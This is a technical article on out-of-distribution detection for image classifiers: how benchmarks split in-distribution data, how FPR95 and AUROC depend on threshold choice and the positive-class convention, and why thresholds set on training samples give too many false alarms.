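# How to split and calibrate data when evaluating out-of-distribution detectors

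## What do training, calibration and test data each do in out-of-distribution detection?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the same distribution as a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, cannot output "none of these". A network trained on ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks, will assign a photograph of a mountain to one of them, often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the term "OOD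 detection" and showing how existing datasets could supply the unfamiliar inputs.

Samples from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and samples from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) describes the usual experiment. A researcher picks two datasets whose classes do not overlap and calls one ID and the other OOD. The researcher trains the detector on part of the ID dataset, then tests how well it distinguishes the remaining ID data from the OOD dataset. The remaining ID data has more than one use, which complicates splitting it.

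### A score and a threshold

Most detectors combine a score function $S$, which gives each input $x$ a number, with a threshold $\lambda$. The detector flags $x$ as OOD if $S(x) > \lambda$ and otherwise lets the classifier's answer stand. From here on, a higher score means a more unusual input. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for these detectors, uses the same direction, but many papers use the opposite one.

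Many detectors are "post-hoc", meaning that they compute a score from a trained classifier's outputs or internal activations without changing the classifier. These detectors differ in how they depend on training data, as three simple scores show.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed detecting OOD inputs with the maximum softmax probability, a method that requires only the classifier. The network outputs one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The OOD score is the negative of the largest probability, $S(x) = -\max_c p_c(x)$, so an image with a top probability of 0.40 counts as more unusual than one with 0.99.

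A nearest-neighbour score works on features, the list of numbers the network computes in its next-to-last layer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale each feature vector to length one and store the vectors of all the training images. The score of a new image is the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest stored vector. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The detector therefore needs the stored training vectors whenever it scores an image.

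The Mahalanobis score keeps only a summary of them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to the features of each class. They estimate a mean $\hat\mu_c$ for every class and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, a description of how the features spread, that all classes share. With $f(x)$ for the features of input $x$, the score is the squared distance to the closest class:

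$$S(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \, \hat\Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. With a single feature, the score is the squared number of standard deviations between the image and the nearest class mean. Sun and colleagues object to the Gaussian assumption because the features of each class failed their normality test. They use this result to argue for measuring distances to the stored images directly.

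### Error rates, on twenty scores

At a given threshold, a detector's false alarm rate is the share of ID samples it flags as OOD, and its detection rate is the share of OOD samples it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

Take ten ID images and ten OOD images with these invented scores:

- ID: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15
- OOD: 7, 10, 11, 13, 14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20

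Suppose an engineer will tolerate one false alarm per ten ID images. A threshold of 12 meets that limit, because 15 is the only ID score above it. Seven of the ten OOD scores are above 12, so the detection rate is 70%, and the detector misses the images that scored 7, 10 and 11.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random OOD sample scores higher than a random ID sample, so it can be calculated by counting pairs. There are 100 pairs here. The OOD score of 7 is higher than six ID scores, 10 and 11 are each higher than eight, 13 and 14 are each higher than nine, and the other five are each higher than all ten. The OOD sample therefore scores higher in 6 + 16 + 18 + 50 = 90 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 90%. Random guessing would give about 50%.

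The AUROC stays at 90% whether the engineer sets the threshold at 12 or at a much worse value. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) illustrates this with simulated detectors, two of which reach an AUROC of 100%. One leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, while the other would start making mistakes if its threshold moved slightly. A perfect AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but the engineer still has to find it.

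The engineer's 10% false alarm rate is also somewhat suspect. The engineer chose the threshold of 12 by looking at these same ten ID scores, and that choice set the false alarm rate on them. Ten fresh ID images might score 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 13 and 17. Two of those scores exceed 12, so the measured rate would be 20%.

Most papers report both AUROC and FPR95. FPR95 usually means the share of OOD samples that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID samples, so lower is better. Using one CIFAR-10 classifier and averaging over five OOD datasets, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 57.7% for the maximum softmax probability, 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score and 29.2% for the nearest-neighbour score. These averages combine very different results. The Mahalanobis score's FPR95 was 9.2% on photographs of house numbers and 83.5% on photographs of places.

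That ranking does not hold on every benchmark either. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images from the validation set of ImageNet-1k that belong to none of the dataset's 1,000 classes. With a large classifier, EVA02-L, the nearest-neighbour score had the worst FPR95 of the three at 75.3%, compared with 70.5% for the softmax score and 66.7% for the Mahalanobis score. But the nearest-neighbour score had a better AUROC than the softmax score, 78.3% to 74.4%. The two metrics can disagree because FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, while AUROC covers all of them.

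### Which samples are "positive"?

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", but papers differ in which samples they treat as positive. A false positive is an OOD sample classified as ID if ID samples are positive, or an ID sample classified as OOD if OOD samples are positive.

For the twenty scores, the false positive rate depends on which class is positive, yet either result could be reported as "FPR90". The example uses 90% because ten scores per class cannot give 95%. With ID as positive, accepting nine of the ten ID images puts the threshold at 12, and the detector wrongly accepts three of the ten OOD images, or 30%. With OOD as positive, catching nine of the ten OOD images lowers the threshold to 9, and the detector wrongly flags two of the ten ID images (those scoring 12 and 15), or 20%.

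The gap can be much wider, and it can reverse a comparison. Two of the detectors simulated by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues have the same AUROC of 84.7%. When both catch 95% of OOD samples, the first looks better because it wrongly flags 46.3% of ID samples, compared with 60.8% for the second. But when both accept 95% of ID samples, the first misses 80.1% of OOD samples and the second misses only 46.5%.

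Recent work still disagrees about whether ID or OOD is the positive class. Lee and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, Rozumnyi and colleagues, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) all treat ID as positive. Novello and colleagues treat OOD as positive, and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and *What Information Matters?* (2026) likewise define FPR95 as the share of ID samples that are misclassified. The OpenOOD benchmark used ID as positive in *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) but switched to OOD in version 1.5. Software libraries differ too. PyTorch-OOD gives OOD samples the label 1 (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), while the evaluation code of the detectors library gives that label to ID samples.

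A real result makes the translation concrete. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and used LSUN, a dataset of scenes, as OOD data. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images, their detector flagged 90.9% of the LSUN images. In the two vocabularies:

| What happened | Share | Name if ID is positive | Name if OOD is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
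| ID accepted | 95% | true positive rate | true negative rate |
| ID flagged (false alarm rate) | 5% | false negative rate | false positive rate |
| OOD flagged (detection rate) | 90.9% | true negative rate | true positive rate |
| OOD accepted | 9.1% | false positive rate, hence "FPR95" | false negative rate |

A reader can convert between the two conventions if the threshold is the same. For instance, *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) treats OOD as positive and reports the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate, which is 100% minus the common FPR95. But a reader would need the original scores, not just the table, to calculate the FPR95 of a paper that treats OOD as positive, because that FPR95 uses a different threshold, the one that catches 95% of the LSUN images.

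The choice of positive class matters because the two versions take their thresholds from different data. If OOD is positive, the threshold depends on the OOD test samples and changes with each OOD dataset. Nobody who deploys a detector has those samples in advance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from ID data, or from separate OOD samples not used in the final test, and that it should stay the same across all OOD test sets. Fixing the share of accepted ID samples keeps it the same.

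The AUROC doesn't have this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the class labels and flipping the sign of the score leaves it unchanged. For FPR95, writing out both rates and the class each refers to avoids the ambiguity. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) does this with "FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95", where S-OOD stands for samples of unfamiliar classes. Below, FPR95 always means the share of OOD samples accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID samples.

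### Two meanings of "calibration"

The engineer used ten ID scores as a calibration set to put the threshold at 12. A calibration set consists of ID samples used to set a threshold or to turn scores into conformal p-values (roughly, the rank of a new score among the calibration scores). Calibrating a detector in this sense means controlling how often it raises a false alarm.

Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" in a different sense when they talk about classifiers. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve this, divides the logits by a single constant. Novello and colleagues use both senses in one passage, where they call softmax outputs usually "ill-calibrated" and then explain that conformal prediction requires a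 calibration dataset. Lee and colleagues use the heading "calibration techniques" in a third sense, for methods better described as tuning. They make small changes to the input and weight the network's layers to move ID and OOD scores further apart.

A classifier with poorly calibrated probabilities can still work well as a detector. The digit network's 91% confidence in random noise is far too high as a probability, since noise is not a digit. Yet Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for telling that noise from real digits, which means the real digit got the higher probability in nine out of ten pairs. A detector needs only this ordering and a suitable cut-off. Conversely, even if a classifier's confidence matched its accuracy perfectly on ID images, an engineer would still have to count how many of those images fall below a given cut-off to find its false alarm rate.

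### Five jobs for data

Building and testing a detector involves five jobs that use samples:

| Job | What the samples determine | Name of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the model | the classifier's weights | training set |
| Fit the score | class means and covariance, or the stored neighbours | training set |
| Tune the detector | settings such as k | tuning set, often with OOD samples |
| Set the threshold | the cut-off, and with it the intended false alarm rate | calibration set, ID only |
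| Measure performance | false alarm rate, detection rate, AUROC | test set, ID and OOD |

These names are used less consistently in published papers. "Validation set" usually means a tuning set, but Rozumnyi and colleagues, like many others, take their ID test images from the ImageNet-1k validation set.

Not every detector needs all five. The maximum softmax probability has no separate score to fit and, in its plain form, nothing to tune. For their Mahalanobis detector, Lee and colleagues fitted both the classifier and the Gaussians to the training images. They used a separate set of 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images to choose the size of the input changes and the weights of the layers, and reported results on test images.

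Studies often use the same samples for more than one job, sometimes deliberately. Rozumnyi and colleagues set their threshold on the same 48,365 ID images they use for evaluation. The false alarm rate on those images is 5% by construction, so only the results on the OOD images are informative. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same images to define the score and set the threshold. Its nearest-neighbour detector measures the distances among the images of a reference dataset and puts the threshold at the distance that only a chosen fraction of those images exceed. New ID images will trigger false alarms at the chosen rate only if they lie about as close to the reference images as the reference images lie to one another.

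Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier papers for choosing a detector's settings on the test samples, which makes the reported results too optimistic. They hold out separate ID and OOD samples for tuning instead.

Using separate samples for each of the five jobs would be the cautious choice, but ID samples are limited. Each one that a researcher holds back to set the threshold is one fewer for training the classifier or measuring the result. Researchers therefore need to know which jobs can safely share samples, and how sharing affects the false alarm rate, the detection rate and the AUROC.

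## How do published benchmarks divide their in-distribution data?

Most researchers who publish OOD detection results split the ID dataset into a training set and a test set, and take the threshold from the test scores rather than from separate ID samples. In open-set recognition, a closely related field, some researchers take it from the training samples instead. Those who use conformal prediction hold back a separate calibration set.

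### Training set and test set only

The two-way split is convenient because standard datasets already come in two parts. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A researcher trains the classifier on the training images, scores the test images and an OOD dataset, and reports the AUROC and FPR95. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes much the same procedure.

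A tutorial for TorchUncertainty, a library for estimating how uncertain a network is, shows this kind of evaluation in a few lines of code. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.4% of the test images correctly. The library then scores the same test images and the house-number photographs of SVHN, without the user choosing a threshold. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, the AUROC is 83.0% and the FPR95 is 56.1%. With the largest logit, they are 73.9% and 79.6%. The tutorial does not state which class is positive, so this FPR95 could be either of the two versions.

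FPR95 still needs a threshold, which the software takes from the test scores. The evaluation code of the detectors library joins the ID and OOD test scores into one list, computes the receiver operating characteristic curve, and selects the point that accepts 95% of the ID samples. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, this threshold accepts 9,500 and rejects 500.

Even a detector that assigns scores at random therefore has a 5% false alarm rate on those images, so FPR95 is no evidence that a threshold set in advance would give 5% false alarms on new images.

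This has little effect when the test set is large. If a threshold flags exactly 5% of 9,000 independent ID images, its false alarm rate on fresh images from the same distribution will typically be within about a quarter of a percentage point of 5%. The published FPR95 is then a fair estimate of how the detector would do with a well-chosen threshold. But an engineer may have to choose the threshold from far fewer images, or from images the network trained on, and FPR95 does not test that step.

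The convention is still current: Rozumnyi and colleagues used it in September 2026.

### The protocol of Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues introduced their Mahalanobis detector in 2018, along with a test set-up that others later adopted. They trained two standard types of network, DenseNet and ResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested each network on datasets it had not trained on.

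Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, call this "an accepted benchmark". Every detector scores each test image using the activations of the same pre-trained networks. The researcher sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of the ID test images, then reports the detection rate (100% minus FPR95). Haroush and colleagues report the average rate over all pairs of ID and OOD datasets and also the lowest rate, which shows failures that an average can hide.

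Lee and colleagues tuned on OOD images set aside from the same dataset they tested on, and Zhang and colleagues list the paper among those that tuned on test data.

### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evaluation settings of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent choice of datasets. OpenOOD v1.5, their benchmark suite, fixes both the datasets and the splits:

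| ID dataset | ID training images | ID validation images | ID test images | OOD validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 from the official test set | the other 9,000 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1,000 from the official test set | the other 9,000 | the same 1,000 |
| ImageNet-200 | the 200 classes' share of the ImageNet-1K training set | 1,000 from the official ImageNet-1K validation set | 9,000 from the same set | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
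| ImageNet-1K | about 1.2 million | 5,000 from the official validation set | the other 45,000 | the same 1,763 |

The ImageNet-200 counts come from *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025), which uses the OpenOOD splits unchanged. The 1,000 validation images cover 20 categories of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. OpenImage-O contains photographs that belong to none of the ImageNet-1K classes. The pytorch-ood documentation (*Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.openood*) confirms the figure of 1,763 and puts the remaining 15,869 OpenImage-O images in the test set. Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O thus supply both tuning and test images, though Zhang and colleagues made sure that the two share no categories.

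Zhang and colleagues left the ImageNet-1K training set unchanged so that researchers could evaluate any existing pre-trained classifier. As a result, the classifier has not trained on any of the ID validation or test images, so an engineer could use the validation images as a calibration set.

OpenOOD instead uses them to pick the best version of a network saved during training and to choose a detector's settings. If a user turns on the automatic search, which is off by default according to the project's page, the software tries every listed setting and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the ID and OOD validation images.

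The threshold for FPR95 still comes from the test data. Because version 1.5 treats OOD samples as positive, its FPR95 measures the false alarm rate, but at a threshold that changes with each OOD dataset. *COOkeD* uses the same images but treats ID samples as positive, so its FPR95 results are not comparable with those from version 1.5.

OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" version, which expands the ID data with images of the familiar classes that look unlike the training photographs, including 10,000 with artificial corruptions such as blur. The detector should accept a blurred photograph of a dog because it still shows a familiar class. This makes the task much harder. On ImageNet-1K, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for the OOD datasets hardest to tell from ID data. You therefore can't infer the false alarm rate on blurred images from a 5% rate on the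 ordinary test images.

Since 2025, researchers have extended this approach to other kinds of images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) covers medical imaging, and one of its benchmarks uses MIDOG, a collection of 503 microscope slides from ten domains. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) combines the OpenOOD, OpenMIBOOD and ICONIC-444 benchmarks, and tunes its detectors on ID and OOD validation images where a benchmark supplies them. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) splits plant photographs into ID training, validation and test sets, and sets aside 400 OOD images for validation. Its OOD test images come from different datasets, which show cars, textures and flowers.

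### Thresholds from training samples in open-set recognition

An open-set classifier must classify images of known classes correctly and reject images of unknown ones. Researchers often create the unknown classes by dividing a single dataset. For example, they might train on six randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes and use the other four as OOD data. Two open-set methods can set a threshold from the training samples.

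*C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network also receives a class label and learns to reconstruct the image well if the label is right and badly if it is wrong. For a new image, the method tries every known label and uses the smallest reconstruction error as the OOD score. An image from an unknown class should reconstruct badly with every label.

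To find the threshold $\tau$, Oza and Patel compute the reconstruction errors of the training images, once with right labels and once with wrong ones. The errors with wrong labels stand in for unknown classes, so the method needs no OOD samples. They then minimise the expected share of mistakes:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \; (1-p_u)\,P(r_{\text{right}} > \tau) + p_u\,P(r_{\text{wrong}} \le \tau)$$

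Here $r_{\text{right}}$ and $r_{\text{wrong}}$ are the two kinds of error, and $p_u$ is the assumed share of unknown images among future inputs. The first term counts false alarms and the second counts missed unknowns. Since the best threshold lies where few errors of either kind occur, Oza and Patel estimate both probabilities by fitting curves to the tails of the distributions.

This works only if the errors on training images resemble those on new images. Oza and Patel support this assumption with histograms for SVHN, in which the training and test errors look similar. The histograms are weak evidence because the false alarm rate depends on a small part of the tail that is hard to judge by eye.

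Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, use a simpler rule. Their model estimates how probable an image's features are under the training distribution. They find the least probable training image and put the threshold there, with an adjustable allowance $s$. If the OOD score is the negative log-probability, $S(x) = -\log p(x)$, the rule becomes

$$\lambda = \max_{x \,\in\, \text{training set}} S(x) \; - \; s$$

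With $s = 0$, the detector flags no training images, so a single strange or mislabelled one could set the threshold. The rule also assumes that known images in the training and test sets come from the same domain. Even if they do, a network can respond differently to images it trained on than to new ones, which is the subject of the next section.

Much of the published evidence for such methods does not involve the threshold. Oza and Patel's main comparison uses AUROC, and their method scored 89.5% on the divided CIFAR-10, while the best earlier method scored 69.9%. They tested the threshold in a second experiment on photographs of faces. The known classes were twelve people, with 80% of their images used for training and 20% for testing, and up to 5,705 other people were unknown.

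That second experiment is a valid test, because Oza and Patel set the threshold on the training images and measured the results on new ones. But they summarise the results with the F-measure, which combines precision and recall in a single number, so a reader cannot work out how often the system rejected one of the twelve known people.

### A separate calibration set in conformal work

Conformal methods divide the ID data into three parts: one to train the model, one to calibrate the score and one to test the result. Haroush and colleagues split the images of each class into a training part and a validation part, which serves as the calibration set. Their detector summarises the activations in each channel, then in each layer, then in the whole network. The first two steps compare a new image with the training images, and only the last step uses the validation images, to turn the final score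 into a p-value.

They reserve the validation images for that step because the final scores of a validation image and a new image are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution. This is enough to limit the false alarm rate. The final scores of a training image and a new image aren't exchangeable, because the network's weights depend on the training images. Training images can still help to build the score, since this doesn't affect the exchangeability of validation and new images.

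Haroush and colleagues, however, dropped their own safeguard when they ran the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. They estimated every distribution from the training images and set the threshold on the ID test images, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee. When they also tried held-out images, they found that the detection results did not change meaningfully.

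That finding makes sense because setting the threshold to give exactly 5% false alarms on the test images corrects for any general shift in the scores that the training images caused. A researcher who only wants to compare detection rates may therefore lose little by skipping the calibration set, but an engineer who skips it and has no labelled test set for correcting the threshold could miss the intended false alarm rate.

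OpenOOD divides its in-distribution data into three sets, but it uses the validation set to tune the detector and still takes the threshold from the test data, so having three sets is not enough to test a threshold.

### Should a metric depend on the threshold?

In their 2023 paper on evaluation metrics, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticize both AUROC and FPR95 because neither reflects how hard it is to choose a threshold. For example, one imaginary detector for CIFAR-10 and SVHN has an AUROC of 99.0% and an FPR95 of 4.0%, while another has 98.5% and 7.2%. The first looks better on both metrics, but the second leaves a clearer gap between most ID and OOD scores.

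They propose an additional metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. One curve plots the false alarm rate against the threshold, and another plots the share of OOD samples missed. The AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\text{AUFPR} + \text{AUFNR}}{2}$$

AUFPR is the area for false alarms, and AUFNR is the area for missed OOD samples. A lower AUTC is better, and a perfect detector that scores every ID sample 0 and every OOD sample 1 has an AUTC of 0. The imaginary detector with the higher AUROC has the worse AUTC, at 27.1% compared with 20.9% for the other.

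The areas have a simple interpretation. An ID sample with a score of 0.3 causes a false alarm at every threshold below 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to its curve. Averaged over all ID samples, the area is the mean ID score. By the same reasoning, the other area is one minus the mean OOD score. This gives

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{mean ID score} - \text{mean OOD score}\right)$$

The AUTC therefore depends only on how far apart the two means are, which depends on the scale of the scores. The twenty invented scores from the previous section have means of 6.5 for ID and 14.5 for OOD. Dividing them all by 20 gives an AUTC of 30%, while dividing by 100 gives 46%, although both put the scores between 0 and 1. The AUROC remains 90% in both cases, and the detector makes the same decisions if the threshold changes with the scale.

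Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge three limitations of the AUTC: it changes when the scores are transformed, it gives false alarms and missed OOD samples equal weight, and it favours scores near 0 and 1 even where a user would prefer calibrated probabilities. They recommend also reporting error rates at a fixed threshold.

Their experiment with real detectors shows why those error rates are needed. They compared ODIN, which adjusts the softmax score with temperature scaling and small changes to the input, with SNGP, a network designed to keep track of distances between inputs. Both networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers tried a threshold with 5% false alarms and another at which the two error rates were equal on CIFAR-100, which served as separate OOD data:

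| | ODIN on SVHN | SNGP on SVHN | ODIN on Tiny ImageNet | SNGP on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 89.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| AUTC (lower is better) | 40% | 18% | 34% | 26% |
| OOD missed, threshold at 5% false alarms | 50.9% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| OOD missed, threshold from CIFAR-100 | 17.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

The CIFAR-100 threshold reduced the share of SVHN images that ODIN missed from a half to a sixth, but it raised ODIN's false alarm rate to 19.6%. The AUROC of 89.9% does not show this trade-off.

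On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN but missed more than three times as many OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether well-separated scores make detection more robust in practice.

There is also a good argument for leaving the choice of threshold out of a comparison. Oza and Patel describe AUROC as a "calibration free measure", which lets a researcher compare two scores on different scales without first finding a good threshold for each. Haroush and colleagues defend the test-set threshold on similar grounds, as a way "to ensure a fair comparison". If each detector had its own calibrated threshold, one might flag 4% of ID images and another 6%, and the second could then have the higher detection rate just because it flagged more images overall.

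This defence is sound for a researcher comparing scores, but a user who needs to know how a finished detector will behave also needs the false alarm rate on images not used to set the threshold. A paper can report that rate alongside the comparison.

| Convention | Source of the threshold | What the number can tell a user | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | none | how reliably the score ranks OOD above ID samples | the error rates at any particular threshold |
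| AUTC | none; it averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1 | how far apart the mean ID and OOD scores are on the chosen scale | which of two differently scaled detectors makes fewer mistakes |
| FPR95 with ID as positive, including the protocol of Lee and colleagues | ID test scores | the share of these OOD samples missed when 5% of the ID test samples cause false alarms | whether a threshold set in advance would give 5% false alarms |
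| FPR95 with OOD as positive, as in OpenOOD v1.5 | OOD test scores, separately for each dataset | the false alarm rate if the detector must catch 95% of that dataset | the false alarm rate at one threshold for all inputs |
| Open-set F-measure | training samples | the overall quality of decisions on new images | the false alarm rate on its own |
| False alarm rate after conformal calibration | held-out ID calibration samples | whether the threshold works as intended on new ID samples | how many OOD samples the detector catches |

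## What happens when a detector is calibrated on its own training samples?

A detector whose threshold is set on its own training samples usually raises more false alarms than the engineer intended. Fitting a model to a set of samples makes them look more typical than new samples from the same distribution. Their OOD scores are therefore too low to represent future scores, which makes a threshold based on them too low.

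The earlier example with twenty invented scores shows the effect. The engineer, who tolerates one false alarm per ten ID images, put the threshold at 12. Suppose the engineer had instead set it using ten of the network's training images, which scored 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. A threshold of 7 would flag only one of these, but it would flag four of the original ten ID images (those scoring 8, 9, 12 and 15), a false alarm rate of 40%. The detection rate would rise from 70% to 90%, because a lower threshold also flags more OOD images. The AUROC would still be 90%, because the scores of the test images wouldn't change.

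Many researchers avoid the problem by setting the threshold on ID validation data kept apart from the training data, which *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes as the usual practice. The open-set methods of Oza and Patel and of Zhang and colleagues are exceptions, and so is *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (2022), which picks the threshold that gives a 99% true negative rate on the training data.

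### Why training samples get low scores

The problem is most obvious with the nearest-neighbour score. Each training image's own feature vector is among the stored vectors, at distance 0, so with k = 1 every training image scores exactly 0 and the threshold is also 0. A new photograph almost never has exactly the same features as a stored one, so the detector flags nearly everything.

Including a training image's own vector among the stored vectors matters much less with k = 50, the value that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The image's 50th nearest stored vector is the 49th nearest vector other than its own. If the vectors were spread evenly in ten dimensions, that vector would be only about 0.2% closer than the 50th nearest other vector.

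An engineer can exclude each stored image's match with itself, but the network has still trained on that image. Training adjusts the weights to classify the stored images correctly, which can pull their features closer together than the features of new images. Leaving an image out of the store does not undo this, because the weights still depend on that image.

Memorisation can also affect a detector that uses the maximum softmax probability, even though it stores no training images. Suppose a network has memorised its training set, and 95% of the training images get a top probability above 0.999, compared with only 80% of new ID images. A cut-off at 0.999 then wrongly flags 5% of the training images as OOD, but 20% of the new ID images.

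Haroush and colleagues describe the same bias in their own detector, which turns activations into p-values in several steps. If the same images supply both the reference distribution for one step and the p-values for the next, those p-values tend to be larger than those of independent images, so new images look unusual by comparison.

Conformal methods avoid this by fitting the score first and then applying it to held-out samples, as in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) state in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the scoring rule must stay fixed after training, without adapting to the calibration or test samples.

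### A Gaussian example

The bias is easiest to calculate for the Mahalanobis score. The detector estimates the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ from $n$ points drawn from a $d$-dimensional Gaussian, then scores each of those points by its squared Mahalanobis distance. This is Lee and colleagues' detector with a single class and no tuning.

The average score of the $n$ fitted points follows from the definition of the sample covariance, $\sum_i (x_i-\hat\mu)(x_i-\hat\mu)^\top = (n-1)\hat\Sigma$. Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries,

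$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(x_i-\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\hat\Sigma^{-1}(n-1)\hat\Sigma\right) = \frac{d(n-1)}{n}$$

This holds for any data with an invertible sample covariance, even if the data are far from Gaussian. The average training score therefore does not indicate how well the fitted Gaussian describes new data.

A new point scores higher for two reasons. First, the estimated mean is slightly off, and it is off in the direction of the fitted points. The difference between a new point and $\hat\mu$ has covariance $(1+1/n)\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the true covariance. Second, a limited sample will, by chance, vary too little in some directions. The score divides by the variance in each direction, so an ordinary new deviation there looks large. On average, $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ equals $\Sigma^{-1}$ multiplied by $(n-1)/(n-d-2)$, provided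 that $n$ is greater than $d+2$. Together these give an average score for new points of

$$d\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n-1}{n-d-2} = \frac{d(n+1)(n-1)}{n(n-d-2)}$$

The new average is thus $(n+1)/(n-d-2)$ times the training average. For $d = 128$ and $n = 500$, the new average is about 173 and the training average is about 128.

To find the false alarm rate, one needs the whole distribution of each score. For a fitted point, *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives a rescaled beta distribution, which has an upper limit. For a new point, *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (2026) derives a rescaled F distribution, which has none:

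$$S_{\text{fitted}} \sim \frac{(n-1)^2}{n}\,\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\frac{d}{2},\frac{n-d-1}{2}\right), \qquad S_{\text{new}} \sim \frac{d(n+1)(n-1)}{n(n-d)}\,F_{d,\,n-d}$$

Placing the threshold at the 95th percentile of the first distribution, and working out how much of the second lies above it, gives these approximate results:

| Dimensions $d$ | Fitted points $n$ | Average score, fitted points | Average score, new points | Threshold meant to give 5% | False alarm rate on new points |
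|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 500 | 128 | 173 | 151 | 81% |
| 128 | 1,000 | 128 | 147 | 153 | 36% |
| 128 | 5,000 | 128 | 131 | 155 | 8% |
| 128 | 50,000 | 128 | 128 | 155 | 5.3% |
| 2,048 | 50,000 | 2,048 | 2,136 | 2,152 | 40% |

With 500 training points, the threshold is lower than the average new score, so the detector flags most new points. Calibrating on held-out points would have put the threshold at about 217. The highest of the 500 training scores is typically about 171, and even a threshold placed there, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues with no allowance, would flag about half of all new points.

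With 50,000 points, the bias almost vanishes in 128 dimensions but can still be large in higher dimensions. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, produces 2,048 features, for which the same sample size gives about 40% false alarms. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the gap between the two averages is roughly $d^{1.5}/(\sqrt{2}\,n)$ standard deviations of the score. Doubling the number of features therefore requires almost three times as many samples to keep the bias the same.

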